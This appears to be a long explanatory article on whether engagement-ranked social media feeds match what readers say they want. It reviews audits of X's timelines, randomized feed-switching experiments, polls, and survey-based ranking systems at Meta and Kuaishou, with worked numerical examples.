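A site could avoid many of these problems by comparing recommended items with ordinary ones under the same conditions. It would choose at random which kind each reader saw in a given slot, using items of similar age, say all under 30 days old. It would hide scores until the reader had voted and count only votes from people who had reached the end. It would also use items of similar length, so that reaching the end meant roughly the same thing for both kinds.

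In an invented result, each kind of item gets 200,000 impressions:

| Measure | Ordinary items | Recommended items |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Readers who finished | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Upvotes from those readers | 480 | 480 |
| Upvotes per impression | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Upvotes per click | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Upvotes per finished read | 12% | 12% |

The recommended items got 25% more clicks but no more finished reads or upvotes. An analysis of only the readers who finished would have missed this, because it excludes anyone disappointed enough to leave early. Votes per click alone would have suggested that readers approved of the recommended items less, even though those items received as many upvotes from the same number of impressions.

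Suppose instead that the recommended items had received 600 upvotes. Votes per click would be 6% for both, so the extra clicks would have led to upvotes at the same rate as the others. With 540 upvotes, the 2,000 extra clicks would have produced 60 extra votes, a rate of 3%. The new readers would have upvoted half as often as the old ones, but the extra clicks could still be worth having. Even with 400,000 impressions in total, though, chance could only just explain a difference of 60 votes.

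The other 88% of people who finished an article in this example didn't vote. Some of them loved it and some regretted spending ten minutes on it, and the site would have to ask them to find out which.

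## What do readers say about the posts that engagement ranking picks for them?

Researchers can ask readers about their feeds without the site's help. In an outside audit, volunteers install a browser extension that copies the posts a ranked feed has picked for them. The researchers compare these with a second set, usually the newest posts from the accounts each volunteer follows. They need the second set because someone whose ranked feed is full of angry posts may follow angry people, in which case a chronological feed from the same accounts would be just as angry.

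### Twitter users rate both timelines

Milli and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline while an overlay hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements.

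Participants then went through their twenty or so tweets in random order. For each one, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and about politics if the tweet was political. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, indifferent or no). The table compares the ranked tweets with the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets.

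| Measure | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 SD |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 SD |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
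| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |

Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 SD), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). Both effects are small. If the answers were spread evenly over yes, indifferent and no, the rise would be like moving five tweets in every hundred up one step, say from "indifferent" to "yes", and the drop would be like moving about 15 political tweets in every hundred down one step. Since the overall rating rose, readers presumably liked the ranked jokes, sport and other non-political tweets more. Anyone who looked only at the average rating would have missed the drop for political tweets.

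The effect on anger was much larger than either effect on ratings. Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey (anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness) when they saw ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had predicted that ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, because a site benefits when its users come back.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. But in their answers, readers only slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall, and on politics they preferred the chronological one.

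The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Answering the same questions about twenty tweets is also tedious, though the researchers dropped people who failed attention checks. The audit covers only the top of each timeline at one moment, so it can't show how people would feel after a month of using either timeline.

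### A timeline built from readers' answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took each participant's twenty or so tweets, scored every "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference timeline was bound to do well on readers' answers because it was selected using them, so the other changes it produced are more informative.

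Its tweets were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-ranked timeline. They were also less partisan and contained less hostility between political sides. But this was mostly because it removed tweets from the side the reader opposed. Hostility fell mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

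Suppose a Democrat's feed has ten political tweets, six from Democrats and four from Republicans, and two from each group are hostile to the other side. She says she doesn't want to see any of the four Republican tweets, so they are removed. The share of hostile tweets falls from 40% to 33%, but all the remaining hostility is aimed at Republicans, and she no longer sees anything they write. In the actual data, readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the stated-preference timeline and the engagement-ranked one.

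Milli and colleagues reduced this drawback with a small change to the ranking. Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets without showing readers more from their own side. It also added a judgement that readers hadn't made themselves, that hostility is bad for them or for everyone else.

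A real platform might not face the same trade-off. In the simulation, each person's feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other political side that readers would welcome. Milli and colleagues also cite a Facebook study that found the opposite pattern for race and religion, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. They suggest that people may favour their own political side when they reflect as well as when they react automatically.

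### Do promoted posts express what people care about?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranking with people's broader values instead of their ratings of posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension copied each person's "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. The researchers then measured which posts from followed accounts were more likely to appear in For You.

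The researchers used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition, dominance and hedonism. Participants reported how much each value mattered to them, and a language model estimated how strongly each post expressed it. The researchers could then rank the values by their importance to a participant and compare that order with, for example, the order in which the algorithm favoured them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

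For posts from accounts people followed, the average correlation with their own values was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For posts the algorithm promoted, the average correlation was −0.150. X tended to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring and dependability.

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
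|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore looks fairly reliable, though modest. For Republicans, the correlation is close to zero and could be positive or negative.

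Likes and reposts matched people's values quite well, so engagement in general doesn't explain why promoted posts didn't match them well. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. People often reply to argue, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a reader has a 3% chance of liking one post and won't reply to it, but has a 1% chance of liking another and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. If only likes and replies count, the first post scores 0.03 and the second scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.037. The second ranks higher, although the reader is a third as likely to like it.

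This could create a loop in which a user argues with a post, the system predicts more replies to similar posts, and the user sees more of them and argues again. Epstein and colleagues think the loop is stronger for Democrats because the most popular posts on X lean towards Republican values, which gives Democrats more to argue with.

But the evidence for the loop is limited. Epstein and colleagues recorded what people did for 24 hours and collected only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so there were probably only about 65. The study was also observational, so it didn't test how changing the weight on replies would affect the feed. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test their explanation.

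### How far to trust the value labels

The labels came from a model, and people often disagree about which values a post expresses. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) collected over 32,000 ratings from 1,079 people. Everyone who rated a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Labels from an off-the-shelf language model matched people's ratings even less than people's ratings matched each other. The team therefore trained a model that adapts to each person after a few sample ratings, and its labels matched a person's own ratings better than other people's ratings did.

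Random errors in the labels would pull the correlations towards zero, so they can't easily explain a negative one, but systematic errors might. For example, if the model tended to miss caring in jokes and the algorithm promoted jokes, X would seem to demote caring more than it really did.

A bigger limitation is that the values in a post don't measure whether someone wants to read it. A reader who cares deeply about nature may be glad to see a post from a politician who wants to drain a wetland. Milli and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted to see such tweets, which is much closer to asking whether they endorse them. The −0.150 therefore doesn't show that users regretted reading the posts X promoted.

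Some coverage went beyond the evidence. Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, claims in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The figures on likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, suggest the opposite. In the same article, senior researcher Michael Bernstein makes the more defensible claim that people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more.

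### X's reply

X didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, whom the news site calls X's former head of product, posted a reply. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) quotes him confirming that the algorithm had once favoured replies but saying this was "no longer true". Bier wrote that X had learned that angry replies led people to see more ragebait (posts designed to provoke). He said that a month before his post, X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

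The article gives no data for that last figure, and nobody outside X appears to have checked it. But Bier's account is useful evidence about the earlier ranking, because it comes from inside the company and agrees with the explanation that Epstein and colleagues could only suggest. It also means their data, from autumn 2024, may describe a feed that no longer exists. If Bier is right, X greatly reduced the problem by changing one weight in its formula while still ranking by engagement.

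### What happens when people switch feeds

Audits compare sets of posts, but they don't show what people do after weeks with a different feed. Two large experiments assigned feeds at random. In the first, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. The switch substantially changed the amount and type of political content and led people to use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

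Gauthier and colleagues ran the second experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Ranking increased use among people who had been on the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 82.1% used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching also raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. Among people who had used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by only 0.06 SD, which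 could have been chance.

The two feeds showed very different posts. The figures below come from participants who let an extension record the first 100 posts in each.

| Measure | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per post, average | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Likes per post, median | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
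| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political posts of any kind | 46.5% | 50.2% |

Posts from news organisations fell by more than half, which is the most important change for people who use X to follow the news. About 70% of participants used the site for hard news. Participants didn't rate the posts, so the experiment can't show whether they missed the news reports. Switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on wellbeing, but a general question about wellbeing may be too general to detect dissatisfaction with a feed.

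Switching to the ranked feed also made people more likely to follow conservative activists and moved their political views slightly to the right, by 0.12 SD on an index of views on policies and current events. Switching the ranking off didn't have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts they discovered through the ranked feed, though people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the study didn't measure.

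Following an account is more deliberate than clicking on a post, so the new follows may mean that ranking introduced people to things they wanted. But they also change the chronological feed, which audits use as a baseline. After the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than people who hadn't. Because a chronological feed reflects years of earlier recommendations as well as the reader's independent choices, these audits may miss part of ranking's effect.

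### Which feed do people say they want?

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

People who prefer one kind of feed don't necessarily dislike the other. An earlier survey, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, asked people to rate each approach separately. In it, 76% rated chronological order very good or somewhat good, but 48% also approved of algorithms that consider a user's interests and a post's popularity. Posts chosen by an editorial team or a trusted user came last, with 35%.

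Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on a YouGov poll of Americans, suggests that the heaviest users prefer algorithms because they adapt to them and even learn to like them. But people who already like ranked feeds will probably spend more time on them, which would produce the same figures. The report also notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, so part of the difference between heavy and light users may be a difference between generations. A single poll can't separate these explanations, so a pollster would have to follow the same people as their use rose or fell.

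The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, either. In the X experiment, people who had chosen the chronological feed used X slightly more often than the others and were more likely to use it for hard news. A poll about "social media" combines the answers of people who may want different things, such as someone who checks X ten times a day for news and someone who spends the evening watching short videos.

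YouGov found that 46% of people say they prefer chronological feeds, while 24% on X used one in 2023. The figures come from different groups, so they only suggest that more people prefer these feeds than use them. Some people may not know about the setting or may never get round to changing it. Others may have tried the chronological feed and found it dull.

Australia may provide a better test. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the government's move to make chronological feeds the default as a possible trial for other countries. Parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature in November, according to *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (Channel 4 News, 2026). If most Australians turn ranking back on, it will be hard to argue that people use ranked feeds only out of inertia. If few do, the result will be ambiguous,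 because people may stay on the chronological feed out of inertia too.

### Twenty young adults who showed a gap

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 about why the news they engage with differs from the news they want. All of them said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, rates as unreliable. They mostly blamed the feed, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality.

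The study can't show how common the gap is, because it excluded people who didn't have one. The recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people checked for a gap had one, but all 38 were paid volunteers from a research website, and a different definition of the gap might change the count.

The researchers also asked participants to build a news feed for an invented person. Participants chose more reliable and more varied posts, and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. Using an invented person was meant to reduce the temptation to look good, but it may have had the opposite effect, because people may well pick worthier reading for somebody else than they would open themselves. Still, participants weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance, and took the invented person's circumstances into account.

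### Weak self-control, polite answers or different moments?

The simplest explanation for the gap is weak self-control, as in the model with an impulsive and a reflective self. This fits the Twitter results on politics, where the ranked tweets were angrier and people wanted them less. It fits the overall results less well, since readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets. Failed attempts to cut down would be better evidence of weak self-control than low ratings, but none of these studies asked about them.

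Some of these answers may reflect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make us look good. People may say they want fewer angry political posts because they don't want to admit that they enjoy them. But this bias can't fully explain the Twitter results. People who only wanted to appear high-minded would have rejected hostile tweets whichever side they attacked, but participants rejected attacks on their own side and kept attacks on their opponents. The bias may matter more in polls, where saying that you prefer a chronological feed has no consequences and suggests that you are in control of your reading.

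Clicks and survey answers can also differ and still both reflect what people want, if people want different things at different moments. A reader may want jokes on the bus and a long report on Sunday. Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted "tweets like" the one on the screen, which is a question about future tweets in general, while a click concerns one tweet now. Someone can enjoy one furious post a day, click on it, and say no to more without being weak-willed or dishonest.

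A person who cares about equality may reply to a post because it attacks equality. They may be glad they replied and still not want more posts like it. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, a study based on interviews, young people described engaging with posts out of curiosity, concern, disagreement or a wish to support someone, and then seeing more posts like them. The interviews record their impressions of the feeds rather than log data, but the motives are believable and few of them involve a failure of self-control.

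Some preferences never show up in clicks because readers can't tell which articles have the qualities they want. *The Missing Link*, a 2026 article on institutions for online information, gives the example of fact-checking. A reader may strongly prefer fact-checked articles, but even a perfectly disciplined reader can't favour them if the feed doesn't mark them. The article adds that clicks can't capture everything users value, though feeds aren't necessarily misaligned with all of their users' interests.

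These explanations are compatible, and their mix probably varies by type of post. People often enjoy social media and disapprove of it too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2026, 61% of Americans said that social media companies needed firmer oversight, while 70% enjoyed social media, according to The Straits Times' *Three in five Americans favour stronger oversight of social media companies*. On current evidence, people wanting different things at different moments seems to explain at least as much as weak self-control does, partly because it also accounts for the posts that people like, share and rate highly. Weak self-control is most plausible as an explanation for angry political posts.

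A site or a research team could separate the explanations better by asking the same person about the same post more than once:

- **Ask at different times.** Researchers could ask straight after the click, that evening and a week later. If people endorse a post at first and regret it by evening, impulse is a likely reason. If their answers depend mostly on whether they are on the bus or at home, different moments are a better explanation.
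- **Offer a limit.** The site could let people cap the number of angry political posts they see. People who struggle to resist such posts should welcome the cap and keep it, while people who were only being polite should turn it off or never use it.
- **Make the answers count.** The researchers could tell a random half of participants that their answers will decide what they see next week, and tell the rest that the answers are only for research. If politeness drives the answers, people in the first group should admit to wanting more gossip and quarrels.

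The last test needs a feed that ranks posts by readers' answers, and researchers have begun to build such feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that feeds ranked by the values people chose for themselves differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones.

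## Can a feed be ranked by what readers say they value?

The Twitter audit could rebuild people's timelines from their stated preferences because participants had answered a question about every tweet. A live site can't ask its users about every item, but it can ask a small random sample of people about an item they have just seen, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up were already using surveys about single items.

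### Who was asked and who replied

A site has to correct survey answers before ranking its feed by them, because the people who reply aren't typical readers. In a hypothetical example, a news site with 100,000 readers picks impressions at random and asks 10,000 readers about one each: "Was this worth your time?" Daily readers see far more items, so they get most of the questions, and they also reply more often.

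| | Daily readers | Occasional readers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Asked | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Replied | 600 | 100 |
| Said yes | 420 (70%) | 40 (40%) |

Of the 700 people who replied, 460 (66%) said yes. But each daily reader who replied represents 10 people the site asked, and each occasional reader represents 40. Weighting the answers accordingly lowers the share to 58%.

Daily readers were also more likely to be asked in the first place. To correct for both problems, the site uses

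weight = 1 / (chance of being asked × chance of replying)

This gives 1 / (0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 33 for a daily reader and 1 / (0.05 × 0.025) = 800 for an occasional one, and the share falls to 46%. The 58% is an average over impressions, while the 46% is an average over readers. A site has to decide which matters more, because averaging over impressions counts someone who visits ten times a day more than someone who visits once a week.

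Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 46% depends mostly on 100 occasional readers, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the raw figure. The weighted figure is also accurate only if the people in each group who replied resemble those who didn't. If bored readers ignore the question, the true share is even lower.

Real systems use more than two groups. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes a survey system at Meta that estimates each person's chance of replying from their age, region, activity and time on the platform. *USM* (2024) applies similar corrections to surveys about bad experiences. After the platform launched a model trained with these corrections, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey complaints about inappropriate content by 2.06%.

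### From answers to a ranking score

The site then trains a model to predict the answers. Meta's model for Reels estimates the chance that a user would give a video a good rating, using predictions that Meta's main ranking system already makes and other information about the user and the video.

The simplest way to use the estimate is to multiply it by a weight and add it to the score. Suppose a site ranks by predicted clicks and gives a predicted "yes" a weight of 0.2. A story about the mayor with a 12% chance of a click and a 30% chance of a yes scores 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18. A budget report with chances of 6% and 70% scores 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20 and moves ahead of the mayor story.

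Bakhshi and colleagues change the score only when the model is fairly sure. With p as the predicted chance of a positive answer:

- if p is above 0.76, the item gets a fixed boost, α
- if p is below 0.38, the item loses β × (0.38 − p)
- if p is in between, the score stays the same

They set the upper limit so that about 80% of boosted items would be ones people rated positively, and the lower limit so that about 60% of demoted items would be ones people rated negatively. Roughly two in five demotions are therefore mistakes, although an item just under the lower limit is demoted only very slightly.

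Predictions of this kind are usually weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. But weak predictions can still help a feed that shows a few items out of hundreds. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of items by prediction have predicted scores averaging about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so their actual answers should average about 0.2 × 2.7 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations above the mean.

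The wording of the question matters at least as much. Participants in the workshop reported getting different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" People gave almost only fours and fives on five-point scales. To avoid this, YouTube used a scale with one bad option ("not good") and four good ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

By 2024 there was some evidence that survey predictions could improve a feed. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted answers about whether political posts were worth people's time reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models correlated with whether people keep coming back over the long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation. Since then, companies have published results from live tests, mostly on short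 videos.

### What Meta's 48.3% measures

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses surveys to rank Reels. It asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a five-point scale, and Meta converts each answer to yes or no before training the model.

Meta's post gives three measures comparing its survey model with the old rules it used to guess people's interests. Social Media Today mixed two of them when it reported that the surveys had raised Meta's "alignment with true user interests" from 48.3% to more than 70%.

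| Measure | What it means | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the videos predicted to match, the share that did | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos that did match, the share it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Of all predictions, the share that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3% figure is the precision of the old rules, and the figure above 70% is evidently the accuracy of the new model. Precision rose by about 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12. Neither metric measures the share of Reels shown to people that match their interests.

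The three measures together imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched. The old and new figures both give this result, which suggests that Meta tested the two methods on similar data. A system that guessed "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

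Meta then tried the model in an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the site's content rules fell by 0.34%. The better ratings are the least surprising result, because Meta had trained the model on the same kind of survey. The rise in engagement suggests that the old ranking was missing videos that people would both watch and rate highly. Meta's post doesn't give the length of the test, margins of error or a definition of total engagement.

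### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues compared the question about interests with two others. The first was "Was this video worth your time?" The second was how likely the viewer was to come back to the app for more posts of the same kind. They collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then checked whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day.

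Without any survey answers, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answers about interests or time made no significant difference (78.2% and 78.0%). Adding the answers about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%, so they used that question for ranking.

In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by only 0.03% (±0.026%), while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. (These changes are given as percentage points in the paper's text but as percentage changes in the table's heading. The heading is probably right, because a number of visits can't change by a percentage point.)

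This question is a less direct measure of what readers endorse than the two that failed. Someone who wishes they opened the app less could truthfully answer "very likely". A company that tries several questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits may end up with another measure of engagement, collected by survey. The failure of the other two questions suggests that a video can be worth someone's time without bringing them back the next day.

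### A week of satisfaction questionnaires

Li, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, asked a more direct question in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Their questionnaire asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". It appears on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer it less than 2% of the time, so the platform gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

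If a ranking model learned from these answers and from ordinary behaviour in the same way, the behaviour would swamp the answers. Li and colleagues therefore give the answers their own small branch of the model:

1. The main part of the model learns from watching, likes and other behaviour, as before.
2. The small branch learns only from the questionnaires. The two parts can use each other's output, but training one doesn't alter the other directly.
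3. An extra training step takes pairs of videos with better and worse answers and pushes the main part to score the better one higher. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses.

Only the main part ranks videos once the system is live. Li and colleagues compared it with the platform's existing model for seven days in two parts of the service, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

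| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and engagement both improved, though by less than at Meta. Li and colleagues call the gains statistically significant but don't give margins of error.

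The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who leave sooner because the opening misled them never see it. Meta's return survey could follow any video, including skipped ones, so it can record that kind of disappointment.

The companies that run these systems produced all of these results, and no outsider has the data to check them. The results also concern video, where people have usually seen some of the item by the time they answer. A news site would have to decide whether to ask about the headline or the article. It would also have to survey people who didn't click, in order to count readers like the commuter who was glad to learn from the headline that the harbour bridge was closed.

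### Inferring value from a rare button

A site can also use the few strong opinions that people volunteer. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with Twitter's notifications about tweets. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification, then used a rare signal, the "See less often" button, to work out how more common behaviour relates to value. They called this signal the anchor and assumed that nobody presses the button on a notification they value.

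The method also needs to know how often people click on things they don't value. Twitter had sent some notifications at random, and the researchers assumed that all of these were worthless, while half of those chosen by the algorithm were valuable. The following figures are invented, but the steps show the idea:

1. People click on 10% of the algorithm's notifications and 7% of the random ones. In every 100 notifications from the algorithm, 50 are worthless and get 3.5 clicks. The other 6.5 of the 10 clicks are on valued ones, so a click means a 65% chance of value.
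2. People press "See less often" on 1.4% of the notifications they click. All of these presses must come from the worthless 35%, so people press it on 4% of the worthless notifications they click.
3. Among clicked notifications that people also reply to, they press it on only 0.2%. That is a twentieth of 4%, so about 5% of these notifications are worthless and 95% are valued.

The last step assumes that people who click a worthless notification are equally likely to press the button whether or not they reply.

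People often need to open a notification before they can tell that they dislike it, so a click may come before "See less often". A version of the model that ignored this link counted clicks as evidence against value. Adding the link reversed the result, making clicks evidence of value.

| Behaviour | Chance of value, link ignored | Chance of value, link included |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 32% | 65% |
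| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

This order seems sensible, and Twitter didn't have to choose a weight for each behaviour by hand. But Milli and colleagues tested only whether the model's inferences matched their expectations. They didn't compare the inferences with survey answers, though they recommend doing so.

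The 93% for replies looks doubtful given what X later said about angry replies. Someone enjoying a quarrel has no reason to press "See less often", so the model counts the quarrel as valued. The same applies to posts that people can't resist and later regret, because an anchor can only identify the kinds of disappointment that make people press the button.

Complaints carry useful information even though they are rare. In a 2022 Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when Facebook predicted dislikes from signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, and ranked posts by those predictions, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. This is better evidence that rare signals are useful than the Twitter model provides, because Facebook checked the result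 against users' own ratings.

### Ideal preferences and value sliders

People can also say what they would ideally like to read or watch, which is a higher standard than satisfaction with the last video. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) describes a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, in which recommenders used either a person's actual preferences or their ideal ones in real time. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to think their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service.

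This is the clearest case here of clicks and reported benefit moving in opposite directions. At Meta and Kuaishou they rose together, perhaps because those companies asked about interest and satisfaction rather than ideals, and made only limited changes to rankings that still depended mostly on behaviour. The number of clicks a site loses by ranking by readers' answers therefore seems to depend on what it asks and how much weight it gives the answers.

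Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people choose values directly. Their system uses a language model to score posts on X for Schwartz's 19 values, as Epstein and colleagues did. It multiplies each score by the weight the user gives that value, then reorders the feed by the total. In an experiment with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about their values. In another, 250 people set the weights with controls and watched their own feeds change.

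Participants then saw the value-ranked feed and X's original feed without labels and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, but this became harder as they combined more values, until the difficulty levelled off.

Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the new order and X's order was 0.06. Kendall's tau is the share of post pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At 0.06, the lists agreed on about 53% of pairs. A random shuffle would agree with X's order on about 50%, so the low score doesn't show that the value-ranked feeds were better. The test of whether people could recognise their values showed that the new order wasn't just a shuffle, but it didn't measure whether they preferred reading the re-ranked feeds.

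Such controls may get little use. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults have a large effect. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

The workshop participants speculated that generative AI might make controls easier to use by letting people describe what they want. El Malki and colleagues have since built such a system for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Fifteen users made feeds by writing requests in ordinary language. They found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but this took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed the work, while others found it a strain. Their feedback suggested combining written requests with engagement to build feeds.

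### Flattery, fatigue and gaming

People may give answers that make them look good. This is probably a small problem when they are asked whether a comic video matched their interests, and a larger one when they are asked what they would ideally read. The ideal-preference experiment doesn't rule it out, since people who ask for worthier recommendations may also feel obliged to say they benefited. The greater willingness to pay is harder to explain this way. A site can test for this bias by asking some people whether they liked a post and others whether people like them would like it. If the second group reports much more interest in gossip, the first group is probably understating its own.

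Frequent surveys annoy people, and tired users either stop replying or tap any answer to dismiss the question. At Kuaishou's rate of 0.5%, someone who watches 200 videos a day would see about one questionnaire a day and, with a 2% response rate, answer one every 50 days, which seems tolerable. But a site that asks more often to get more answers may drive away the occasional users whose replies are already scarce. It should limit how often it asks each person and track the response rate in each group, because weights based on last year's repliers may be wrong for this year's.

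Random surveys are harder for outsiders to manipulate than likes, because nobody can choose to receive one. Low response rates weaken this protection. If a publisher hired 1,000 accounts to watch a video, about five would get a questionnaire, and all five would answer "Satisfied". Ordinary viewers would have to watch the video more than 50,000 times to produce five answers of any kind. The damage depends on how much those five answers affect a model that learns from many videos at once, but either way a site should limit the weight of accounts that always reply.

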